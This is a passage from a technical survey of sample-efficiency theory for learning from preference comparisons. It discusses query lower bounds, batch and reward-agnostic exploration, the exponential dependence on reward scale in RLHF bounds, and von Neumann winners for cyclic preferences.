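Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove the matching lower bound for contextual dueling bandits in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a user's request, and chooses two actions for it. This is learning from trajectories with H = 1, so the bound applies to longer episodes too.

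The proof starts with an ordinary bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1. In each round the learner plays an arm and decides whether to look at the reward. In problem 1, the best arm's mean reward is Δ higher than every other arm's. Problem 2 is identical except that the mean reward of one inferior arm, a, is 2Δ higher than in problem 1, which makes a the best arm by Δ.

The learner can tell the two problems apart only by looking at arm a's reward. If mean rewards are near 1/2, each look adds about 8Δ² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the learner's data differs between the two problems. Let n be the expected number of looks at arm a in problem 1. The learner fails in problem 1 if it plays a in more than half of the rounds, and in problem 2 if it plays a in at most half. Either failure adds at least ΔT/2 to the regret. By a standard inequality, the two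 failure probabilities add up to at least ½·exp(−8Δ²n).

Now suppose the learner guarantees regret of at most C·T^(1−β) in every problem. Adding the two regrets gives

2C·T^(1−β) ≥ (ΔT/4)·exp(−8Δ²n), so n ≥ log(Δ·T^β/(8C))/(8Δ²).

If Δ is a large enough multiple of C·T^(−β), n must be of order T^(2β)/C². (Two inequalities in the printed proof are slightly wrong, but correcting them changes only the constants.)

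Sekhari and colleagues extend this to comparisons by running a dueling algorithm on the bandit problem. When the algorithm chooses two arms, they play each once and report the arm with the higher reward as the winner, breaking ties with a coin flip. The first arm then wins with the probability given by the linear link. A dueling algorithm that needed fewer comparisons would therefore solve the bandit problem with fewer observations than that problem requires.

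A learner that makes Q comparisons must have regret of at least order T/√Q in some problem, and halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The bound does not determine how regret must depend on d, H or α. For returns that are linear in d features, the earlier example with unknown signs gives a stronger limit. If each weight is 1/√Q or −1/√Q, then Q comparisons leave every sign uncertain, and each wrong sign loses 2/√Q per round, for a total regret of order dT/√Q.

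With the sharper query count above, the rounds in which PR-LSVI makes no query add regret of at most order d^1.5·γ·T/√Q, which exceeds this limit by a factor of √d·γ. The factor γ contains 1/√α, and neither lower bound implies that it is necessary. The factors d³ and H^(5/2) in the main term are a separate problem because more queries don't reduce them.

### When the best option is clearly better

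The lower bound uses hard problems in which the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks as T grows. If the best action always beats the second best by a fixed margin Δ, a learner can eventually stop querying the judge. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm AURORA does this without needing Δ as an input. It keeps every preference function that fits the judge's past answers, and an action remains a candidate if at least one of these functions ranks it best. When only one candidate remains in the current context, AURORA selects it for both sides of the comparison and doesn't query the judge. This adds no regret as long as the true function is among those kept.

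AURORA asks whenever there are several candidates. One of the remaining functions then ranks a wrong action at least as high as the best one, while the true function puts the best action ahead by at least Δ. Since the two functions disagree by at least Δ, the eluder dimension D limits how often this can happen. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the bounds are

regret of order min{√T, D/Δ} and min{T, D²/Δ²} comparisons.

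With D = 10, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is a regret of 100 with 10,000 comparisons, but the real constants are enormous. With two actions, a linear link and 95% confidence, the printed bound on comparisons falls below T, the number of rounds, only when T exceeds 10²⁰. Beyond that point, the proof gives a number of comparisons proportional to D instead of D². The dependence on Δ can't be improved much, because any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T needs at least order A/Δ² comparisons in some problem with A actions and gap Δ.

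AURORA also still works when a few contexts are difficult. If the gap is below 0.1 in only 100 of the million rounds, the regret bound rises from 100 to about 200, and the number of comparisons rises from 10,000 to 20,000.

AURORA's full bounds grow as A² for regret and A³ for comparisons, which makes them useless for a language model choosing among a vast number of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* removes the dependence on A when rewards are linear in d features. Its algorithm, APPO, queries a pair only if its width exceeds a threshold of order Δ/√d. Below the threshold, the chosen action's shortfall is less than Δ, so it must be zero, because every suboptimal action falls short by at least Δ. APPO's regret is of order d²/Δ, and it uses on the order of d²/Δ² comparisons.

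But APPO requires the value of Δ as an input. If the threshold is set for Δ = 0.1 and the true gap is 0.01, regret may keep growing by almost 0.1 per round without the learner ever requesting another comparison. APPO's regret also counts only one of the two actions, since the other is random. In an experiment, a practical variant of APPO fine-tuned a language model using about half as many human preferences as the standard method, direct preference optimization, and the resulting model scored 0.35% higher on a set of benchmarks.

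In a related result, *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (November 2026) bounds how often a learner selects a response that isn't optimal for its user. The bound is proportional to 1/Δ², apart from factors that grow slowly with T.

Gaps are harder to use when episodes have many steps. Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA at each step, which multiplies the bounds on regret and comparisons by H. However, in their setting an expert compares two actions in the current state, assuming that the expert will take over afterwards. Regret is relative to the expert's policy, which the learner can even outperform, because the expert may recognise a better action without normally choosing it. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the closest result is the log T regret of BSAD in tabular problems.

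Even a learner that sees every reward benefits from a gap Δ only after many episodes. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that regret in linear MDPs can be at least of order dH³·log T/Δ over T episodes. With d = H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this lower bound falls below the worst-case rate of d√(H³T) only after about 30 million episodes, ignoring constants.

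## Can exploration be finished before anyone is asked to compare?

The query rule of Wu and Sun reduces the number of comparisons, but the learner still needs each answer before it chooses its next policy. A judge therefore has to be available throughout training. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, move all the questions to the end of exploration. Their algorithm, REGIME, has five steps:

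1. Explore the environment and estimate its transition probabilities.
2. Use the estimates to choose N pairs of policies.
3. Run each pair once and record the trajectories.
4. Ask the judge about all N pairs at once.
5. Fit the reward to the answers by maximum likelihood, then compute the best policy for it.

The first three steps use no information about rewards, which is why the exploration is called reward-agnostic. PEPS2, the two-phase method of Xu and colleagues, also explores first, but it can't collect all its answers at once because its comparisons at each step use a policy learned from answers about later steps. P2R collects comparisons while a reward-based algorithm is running.

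### Choosing the pairs in advance

REGIME assumes that the reward for each step is linear in d known features, with separate weights for every step, so the learner has Hd weights to estimate. As in LPbRL, the uncertainty about a pair of policies is proportional to its width √(zᵀM⁻¹z). Here z is the pair's difference in expected features, and M = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where the sum runs over the differences x of the pairs chosen so far. M doesn't depend on the judge's answers, so the learner can work out how informative a comparison will be before anyone makes it. Statisticians call this experimental design. REGIME repeatedly finds the pair with the largest width under the estimated transitions and adds its zzᵀ to M until it has chosen all N pairs, and only then runs the policies.

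Suppose a delivery robot has four policies and two features, parcels delivered and kilometres driven on the pavement. On average, policy A delivers 4 parcels and drives 1 km, B delivers 3.8 and drives 1 km, C stays in the depot, and D delivers 2 and drives 3 km. With λ = 1, the widths are as follows.

| Pair | Feature difference | Width at the start | After choosing A and C | After also choosing C and D |
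|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| A, C | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A, D | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 2.45 | 1.26 |
| B, C | (3.8, 1) | 3.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| B, D | (1.8, −2) | 2.69 | 2.40 | 1.21 |
| C, D | (−2, −3) | 3.61 | 2.51 | 0.93 |

The learner first chooses A and C, whose features differ most. Comparing them mainly reveals the value of a parcel, so it also settles most of the uncertainty about B and C. The learner then chooses C and D, because it still knows little about the pavement. Choosing A and B instead would reduce the width for C and D only from 2.506 to 2.504, whatever the judge answered, because A and B have such similar features. Repeating A and C would reduce it only to 2.47.

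Widths can overstate the value of comparing very different trajectories. By this measure, one comparison of trajectories 4 parcels apart counts as much as 400 comparisons of trajectories 0.2 parcels apart. But if each parcel is worth 1, a logistic judge prefers the larger delivery 98% of the time, and such a predictable answer carries less information, so the true ratio is about 29. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) accounts for this by choosing policies that maximise the expected Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine the weights. However, the Fisher information depends on the weights, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

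Finding the widest pair is the same intractable search as in LPbRL. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent on the parameters of the two policies, which may find only a local maximum. The guarantee still holds with four times as many comparisons if every chosen pair has at least half the largest possible width.

### How many episodes and comparisons?

Suppose first that the learner knows the transitions. Let θ⋆ be the true weights, θ̂ the fitted ones and π̂ the final policy. The shortfall of π̂ is at most

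(width of π⋆ and π̂) × √((θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ⋆)).

Widths only shrink as M grows, and REGIME always chose the widest pair, so the final width of any pair is at most the average width of the N chosen pairs. That average is of order √(Hd/N) by the determinant argument used for LPbRL. If the features and weights at each step have length at most 1, the second factor is of order √(Hd)/α + √(H³d), where the √(H³d) term allows for unlucky trajectories.

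The published bound on the number of comparisons is of order H⁵d²/(α²ε²), but multiplying the two factors gives only

(H²/α² + H⁴)·d²/ε².

With H = 10, d = 3, ε = 0.1, a logistic judge and returns between 0 and 1, the published bound is 2.3 billion comparisons and the smaller one is 11 million. (The paper's formula for 1/α also contains a slip. For returns up to 10, it gives 485 million instead of 22,000.)

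Neither bound contains the number of states, the number of actions or any measure of how hard the transitions are to learn. Those quantities affect only the number of episodes. The table leaves out logarithms and powers of H.

| Algorithm and environment | Trajectory pairs run | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| LPbRL, tabular | (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² | The same |
| REGIME, tabular | (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² | d²/(α²ε²) |
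| REGIME, linear MDP | (d⁵L + d²/α²)/ε² | d²/(α²ε²) |
| REGIME, low-rank MDP | Depends on the method for learning transitions | d²/(α²ε²) |

With 1,000 states, 5 actions and d = 3, LPbRL's bound on the number of comparisons is about 64,000 times REGIME's. Both algorithms run the same number of trajectories, but LPbRL requires comparisons for all of them, including those it needs only to learn the transitions.

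A low-rank MDP has the same structure as a linear MDP, except that the learner must discover the features that determine the transitions. It still has to know the features that determine the reward. REGIME can use any exploration method that estimates the transitions accurately enough for every policy. In the example with H = 10 and d = 3, the errors in the next-state probabilities must add up to less than 0.00001 on average.

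In a linear MDP, the learner needs only each policy's expected features, not all these probabilities. Each expected feature is the policy's value when that feature is the reward. The learner first collects episodes by rewarding itself for visiting unfamiliar feature directions, then estimates these values by least squares. In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate the policy class. For policies that choose actions by a softmax of linear scores, L is of order H²d. With the powers of H restored, the number of episodes is then of order H¹¹d⁶/ε², or 10¹⁹ for H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The number of episodes therefore need not depend on the number of states, but the bound is far too large to guide an experiment.

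### Comparing single actions

Zhan and colleagues also study a judge who compares two actions in the same state. The judge assesses each action by its advantage, which is the value of taking that action and then following the best policy, minus the value of following the best policy from that state. The learner runs one policy up to step h, then shows the judge two actions for the state it reaches. It fits the advantages and then chooses the action with the highest estimate in every state.

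When the transitions are known, the bound is of order H²d²/(α_A²ε²) comparisons for each of the H steps, where α_A is the smallest slope of the link over possible differences in advantage. These differences can be much smaller than differences in return. If the agent can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most 1, the factor 1/α_A² is only 26 for a logistic judge, compared with the 490 million calculated earlier for whole trajectories with returns up to 10. This benefit disappears if one mistake can lose the whole return, as when a robot falls down the stairs on its first step.

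The questions are also harder to answer. A person may easily tell which of two completed routes is better, but to compare two first turns, they must foresee how the best possible driver would continue after each. Zhan and colleagues assume that the advantages are linear in known features. Linear rewards alone don't guarantee this. In a linear MDP, a linear Q-function for the best policy is enough, because the value of the state cancels when the judge compares two actions.

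### Random rewards instead of a search

A second version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' RPO algorithm avoids the search for the widest pair. It draws the reward weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance proportional to M⁻¹, instead of adding noise to the fitted rewards. As in the first version, a reward-based algorithm then finds a policy for these rewards, and the learner compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

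The random weights are largest in directions that past comparisons have not covered. In the robot example, after the comparison of A with C, the weight on pavement has about three times the standard deviation of the weight on parcels. D is the best policy under 44% of draws, C under 29% and A under 27%. B is never the best, so the learner doesn't waste a query comparing A with B. But two successive draws select the same policy about 35% of the time, and a comparison then reveals little or nothing.

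The proof shows that each draw has at least a 16% chance of giving some policy an advantage over the previous one as large as the widest remaining uncertainty. After the last round, the learner averages the fitted weights from all rounds and finds a policy for the average. Ignoring the episode length, the learner needs on the order of d³/(αε²) comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best, compared with d²/(α²ε²) for REGIME. With d = 10 and a logistic judge, REGIME's bound is about half as large for returns between 0 and 1, but 15 times as large for returns between 0 and 5. The extra factor of d comes from the random draws. The better dependence on α comes from a tighter confidence set, which would improve REGIME's bound in the same way.

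As published, this version of RPO queries the judge in every round. But the answers don't affect which policies it runs, so the learner could record every pair first and collect all the answers afterwards.

### Asking in batches

To keep regret low, the learner has to use some answers before it finishes exploring. LRPO-OD, also by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, collects these answers in batches. It keeps adding noise to the same fitted rewards and recording pairs of trajectories until the determinant of the data matrix, counting the unlabelled pairs, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. It then repeatedly selects the pair from the batch that increases the determinant most, until the selected pairs would provide as much information, by this measure, as asking about every pair once. The judge can answer all the selected questions in parallel.

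The determinant can grow by a fixed factor only about d log T times. With d = 10, C = 1 and trajectory features of length at most 1, a million rounds produce fewer than 200 batches. Regret is of order √((1 + C)·d³T/α), so waiting for a batch to fill increases regret by only a constant factor. In the worst case, the learner still queries on the order of T pairs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer queries. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues shows that regret of order √T requires this many.

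Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. In each of 30 iterations, the standard algorithm PPO optimised the noisy rewards, and the learner generated five pairs of trajectories, each 150 steps long. RPO therefore used at most 150 comparisons, whereas PPO trained directly on the true reward queried it 4,915,200 times. Over ten runs, RPO and both batched versions, with and without selection, performed about as well as PPO with the true reward. LRPO-OD did best and needed significantly fewer comparisons than RPO. With random rewards centred on zero, the final policies were also competitive, but performance during training was poor.

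These savings apply only to the judge. RPO runs 30 PPO updates per iteration, for a total of 900, while the baseline runs 50 in total. If each update uses the same amount of data, RPO needs about 88 million simulated steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. The task was easy, and the simulated judge applied the built-in reward.

### What does it cost to ignore the reward?

Exploring without a reward suits a simulator, where bad trajectories do no harm and the judge's time is scarce. The same recorded trajectory pairs can also be reused for ten judges who weigh parcels and pavement differently, although each judge still has to answer every question.

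The same approach leads to high regret for a robot that works while it learns. REGIME chooses pairs by their features, so it may run the worst policy many times. Like other methods that explore first, it has regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

Some of the judge's work is also unnecessary. A few early answers might show that parcels matter far more than the pavement, which would rule out C. REGIME would still include C in its comparisons, because it chooses them all before receiving any answers. If only 2 of 10 features distinguish the policies that are still plausible, a learner that concentrated on those features would need about 1/25 as many comparisons, since the bound grows as d². *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* argues similarly that, in practical systems, human feedback is less informative when the questions are about behaviour the current policy is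 unlikely to produce, so it selects queries by their likelihood under that policy.

Choosing queries carefully can still greatly reduce the number needed. In a small tabular simulation with linear rewards, the algorithm in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) found a policy within 0.02 of the best after about 70 queries to a teacher, compared with about 200 for a learner that didn't select its queries. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment.

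Data collected in advance are useful only if the learner has chosen the right features. If a judge cares about noise and no feature measures it, the two trajectories in each recorded pair may hardly differ in noise, in which case the learner has to explore again.

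## Why do the bounds grow exponentially with the reward scale?

Most of the bounds so far contain a power of 1/α, where α is the minimum slope of the link. Let R be the largest possible difference between two returns. The slope of the logistic link at a difference x is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is smallest at x = R, so

1/α = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

The factor 1/σ′(R), where σ is the logistic function, is about 5 for R = 1, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. Large values of R are common in practice. For example, if a question has one correct answer and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 99.995% of the time, the returns of the two answers differ by about 10.

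### What a near-certain comparison reveals

The slope of the logistic link at x is also the Fisher information that one comparison provides about a return difference of x. Estimating a difference near R with error at most ε therefore takes on the order of e^R/ε² comparisons.

Suppose trajectories A, B and C have returns of 10, 8 and 0. The judge prefers A to B 88% of the time, so about 13 direct comparisons are enough to tell which is better with 95% confidence. Now suppose the learner instead compares A with C half the time and B with C the other half. C beats A once in 22,000 comparisons and beats B once in 3,000. Almost all the information comes from these upsets, and about 88% of them involve B, so one upset is as informative as one direct comparison of A with B. But an upset happens only once in about 5,300 comparisons, so the learner needs about 68,000 comparisons instead of 13.

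### Why algorithms for language models inherit the factor

A language model is a policy whose starting state is the user's prompt and whose actions are words or parts of words, called tokens. A trajectory is a complete response. Transitions are deterministic, because each token is simply added to the text so far. Training usually maximises

expected return − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a given reward r, the best policy produces each response τ with probability proportional to π_ref(τ)·e^(r(τ)/β). A policy's probabilities therefore imply reward differences, and direct preference optimization (DPO) fits those probabilities to the judge's answers without a separate reward model.

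Online versions of DPO explore only through the randomness of the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, give an example with two responses in which this can fail for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 for β = 0.01. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an optimistic term that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy has already produced. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but not the one on R. If the rewards implied by the candidate policies also have a range of order R, XPO's shortfall after T rounds is of order

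R·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log|Π|/T),

up to logarithms. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C_cov is the coverability coefficient for whole trajectories. The number of comparisons therefore contains a factor e^(4R), which is 485 million for R = 5.

Xie and colleagues call the exponential "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model", because every earlier guarantee contained it. Those guarantees are only upper bounds, but some algorithms do take exponentially long to learn. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses an example with the same rewards as A, B and C, where the reference policy almost always chooses C. XPO draws one response in every pair from the reference policy. With constant probability, A and B win every comparison for about (e^R)/2 rounds, or 11,000 for R = 10. During those rounds, the learner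 can't tell A and B apart. If β is small, it chooses each half the time and loses about 1 unit of reward per round.

Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail too. VPO, another optimistic algorithm, does this but measures optimism against a fixed policy. In a second example by Li and Yan, one response returns 1 and two others return 0. VPO may keep comparing the two bad responses with each other because how each compares with the good one, which is never sampled, remains uncertain. For β = 0.1 and returns up to 1, these comparisons can also continue for 11,000 rounds.

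### Improving the opponent in stages

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor by changing the opponent. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly runs a subroutine called POPO, which keeps the opponent fixed for T rounds. POPO chooses a reward function that fits past answers well and predicts a high win rate against the opponent, then follows the best policy for that function. If win probabilities are linear in d features, POPO's total shortfall in win probability is of order √(dT·log N), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. This bound has no factor 1/α, because the judge's answers measure win probabilities directly.

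The next step converts win probabilities into returns. Let y⋆ be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R·[P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof uses the fact that y beats y′ at most 73.1% of the time. If y⋆ beats y′ at least 80% of the time, its win probability exceeds that of y by more than 1/20, and the inequality holds because the left side is at most R. The same argument applies if y wins less than 45% of the time. In all other cases, both return differences lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.149.

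The inequality is useful only when the opponent is good, and the first opponent is the reference policy, which may be worse than the best policy by R. But if the best response beats that opponent almost every time, POPO's responses must also beat it almost every time, so they are better than the opponent's by at least 1. SE-POPO uses the resulting policy as the next opponent. After about R stages, the opponent's responses are usually within 1 of the best. In the example with A, B and C, the learner finds in the first stage that A and B both beat C. Later stages use A and B as opponents, so the learner soon finds that A is better.

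Each stage adds an error of order R√(d/T) to the probability that the opponent's response is more than 1 below the best. Over R stages this becomes R²√(d/T), and each bad response can lose up to R, so the final shortfall is of order R³√(d/T). SE-POPO therefore needs on the order of

dR⁷·log N/ε²

comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while XPO's factor e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Against the best exponential bounds the advantage appears much later. The bound for RPO, the randomised method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, contains only 1/α, and R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21.

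The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear, which can hold for a fixed list of responses with one feature for each pair. If the rewards are linear instead, the logistic curve makes the win probabilities nonlinear. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by replacing d with a quantity related to the eluder dimension, but they don't show that it avoids exponential growth in R. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, not regret over both policies.

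### How much does the opponent matter in practice?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters in three iterations, using another model as the judge. The table gives results after the third iteration.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score with a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 |
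| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 |

The differences in the first two columns are small. The experiment also doesn't test the staged opponents, because all three methods drew both responses from the current policy and differed only in their exploration terms. The strength of exploration was chosen by its results on AlpacaEval, which makes the last column less convincing.

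A separate test with iterative DPO varied the opponent. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second iteration to −0.02 after the third. When one came from the initial model, the reward rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. The paper's main results show that its printed table swaps the two third-iteration rewards, which are corrected here. The win rates were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. This fits the theory, since a policy that already beats a weak opponent nearly every time can improve a lot without winning much more often.

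### Does a penalty for leaving the reference policy slow learning?

Li and Yan also let the opponent improve, but they update it in every round. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, as PR-LSVI does, and measures optimism relative to the latest policy. They analyse a bandit with A possible responses and no prompts. Regret is the shortfall in the penalised objective, counted for one policy per round. If the reference policy doesn't strongly favour bad responses, regret is of order

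T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in A, R and log T. For a million rounds, the power of T alone is about 1,400 for β = 0.1 and 10,000 for β = 1, compared with 1,000 for √T. Li and Yan conjecture that removing exponential factors always requires a slower rate of this kind when β is positive.

This doesn't conflict with SE-POPO, where the goal is the highest return and β shrinks faster than 1/√T. Without a penalty, Li and Yan's bound is of order (A^1.5·R^1.5 + A²R)√T, which also has the usual √T rate and is polynomial in A and R. Its first term corresponds to A³R³/ε² comparisons, a much better dependence on R than R⁷.

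Faster rates are possible with a KL penalty. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove regret of order (d/β)·log T for a learner that observes rewards, and extend the result to problems with many steps. The regret is logarithmic because the penalised shortfall is at most 1/β times an average squared error in the estimated rewards. These squared errors shrink as 1/t, so their sum over T rounds grows as log T.

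Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain logarithmic regret from comparisons of single responses without any optimism. With returns between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy's probability for each response within a factor e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the reference policy produces reasonably often, but the bound grows exponentially with 1/β. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from this bound, leaving a factor e^(2/β)/β, which is about 5 billion for β = 0.1. Their optimistic algorithm, BT-UCB, has no such factor. Its regret is of order

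min{d/β, √(dT)},

up to logarithms, where d is an eluder dimension. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is 100.

A learner can have low penalised regret and still fall short of the highest return. If the reference policy produces the best response once in 1,000 attempts, the best penalised policy may fall short of the highest return by up to 6.9β. For β = 0.1, that is a shortfall of 0.69 per round, which penalised regret doesn't include.

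BT-UCB avoids an exponential dependence on 1/β without a slower rate, at least for returns between 0 and 1, so the conjecture can hold only for the dependence on R. For β above 2, an example proves it. Suppose β = 4 and the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability. The better response is worth either 13.8 or 17.8 more than the other. The best penalised policy chooses the worse response 3.1% of the time in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The judge, however, prefers the worse response about once in a million comparisons in the first case and once in 54 million in the second. Even in the first case, there is a 36% chance that the judge never prefers the worse response in a million comparisons.

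A policy that hedges between the two cases loses about 0.01 per round in both, or about 10,000 over a million rounds. In general, a gap of about log T forces regret of order T^(1−1/β) in at least one case. For β = 4 this is T^(3/4), while Li and Yan's upper bound is T^(5/6). The argument doesn't rule out √T for β below 2, a range that includes the values of 0.01 to 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT, so the conjecture remains open for those β.

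### Exploration that adapts to past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DEPO, which adds a bonus for pairs whose features differ in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. The bonus is proportional to a width like LPbRL's. For rewards linear in d features, the paper bounds the shortfall in win probability against the opponent by a term of order e^(O(S))·d√T plus a term for the number of candidate reward functions. S bounds the length of the reward vector and so also the return differences. The bound therefore still grows exponentially with the reward scale, even though it is stated in win probabilities, as POPO's is.

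A second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ², where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover all feature directions. Up to the constants and logarithms that both formulas omit, this bound never improves on the first. Zhang and colleagues describe it as tighter when coverage is good, but their feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

The experimental results are better. In the same fine-tuning setup, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons on held-out prompts and POPO won 73.2%, with reported variation of about 0.5 points for each. In a programming test where the judge preferred whichever program passed more tests, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems on the first attempt, compared with 15.2% for XPO and 15.0% for POPO. These experiments scale the bonus by a rule of thumb instead of the confidence radius in the theorem.

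### Which results cover random transitions?

| Algorithm or paper | Transitions | Objective | Dependence on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL, PR-LSVI, RTPQ | Random | Return | Powers of 1/α |
| XPO | Deterministic, possibly unknown | Return minus penalty | e^(4R) in comparisons |
| SE-POPO | Single step | Return | R⁷ in comparisons |
| Li and Yan | Single step, no prompts | Return minus penalty | Polynomial |
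| BT-UCB | Single step | Return minus penalty | Returns fixed between 0 and 1 |
| DEPO | Single step | Win probability | e^(O(R)) |

Xie and colleagues explain that XPO needs deterministic transitions because otherwise a policy's probabilities don't determine the return of each trajectory. The bounds that are polynomial in R cover only single-step problems. In those problems, if there is no penalty, the learner only has to find the best response, not learn how much better it is than a very bad one.

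With random transitions, the better action can depend on the size of a large gap between returns, as in the earlier choices between a safe and a risky action. Suppose the safe action always returns 10, while the risky one returns either 0 or a large payoff, with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.1 if the payoff is 20.2 and worse by 0.1 if it is 19.8. The judge prefers the safe return to the payoff once in 27,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 18,000 in the second. Comparing the payoff with 0 gives even less information, so changing the opponent doesn't help. Any algorithm needs on the order of e^(R/2)/ε² comparisons to find the better action in such problems, where ε is the difference in expected return. Fewer comparisons are enough if the agent can also produce trajectories with returns between 10 and 20, because the learner can then measure the large gap as a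 sum of small ones.

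## What if no reward function explains the preferences?

Suppose a judge prefers trajectory A to B 75% of the time, B to C 65% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. With an increasing link, the first two preferences require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) and the third requires r(C) > r(A), so no reward function explains all three. The cycles between policies described earlier came from random transitions, even though the judge had a reward function.

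Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that a group of judges can produce cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose three people rank the trajectories A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A person picked at random then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Single judges can be inconsistent too. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by Amos Tversky in which people's preferences were intransitive.

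A learner can still fit a reward to cyclic answers, but the result depends on which pairs the judge compares. In the first example, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks A highest. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although A loses to C 60% of the time. If the judge never compares A with B, the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly and ranks B highest, even though B loses to A 75% of the time.

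### The von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner is a policy π⋆, possibly random, with W(π⋆, π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to dueling bandits. One exists because of a property of the game in which two players each choose a policy and the judge decides whose trajectory is better. The game treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise can guarantee winning at least half the time, and the policy that does so is a von Neumann winner.

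Suppose the only options in the example are to produce A, B or C, with probabilities a, b and c. The random policy ties with all three trajectories if

- against A: 0.10c = 0.25b
- against B: 0.25a = 0.15c
- against C: 0.15b = 0.10a.

The solution is a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5.

The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from this ideal:

max_π W(π, π₂) − min_π W(π₁, π).

If both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the best rival's win rate against it, minus 1. A gap of ε therefore means no rival wins more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the time.

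| Policy | Strongest rival | Rival's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 75% | 0.50 |
| Always C | B | 65% | 0.30 |
| A, B and C equally often | A | 55% | 0.10 |
| A 30%, B 20%, C 50% | None | 50% | 0 |

One alternative is the Borda winner, the option with the best average win rate against a randomly chosen option. In the example this is A, but adding two more copies of C makes it B, because B does well against C. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, since a large policy class may contain many identical policies. Adding copies of C doesn't change the von Neumann winner, except that C's 50% is shared among the copies. If a single policy beats every other, that policy is the only von Neumann winner.

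Social choice theorists study the same idea under the name "maximal lotteries." *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it as the target for training language models without a reward model.

### When the winner also has the highest return

If a reward function does explain the answers and transitions are deterministic, the reward-optimal policy is a von Neumann winner. It always produces the trajectory with the highest return, which beats or ties every other trajectory.

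When transitions are random, the von Neumann winner and the policy with the highest expected return can differ under links other than the linear one, as they do for the safe and risky policies described earlier. In the earlier cycle from Xu and colleagues, the three policies have expected returns of 0.208, 0.02 and 0.3. If no others are available, the von Neumann winner plays them 24%, 5% and 71% of the time, for an expected return of about 0.265. Always playing the third policy would raise this to 0.3, but the first policy beats it 52% of the time.

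### Two copies of the environment

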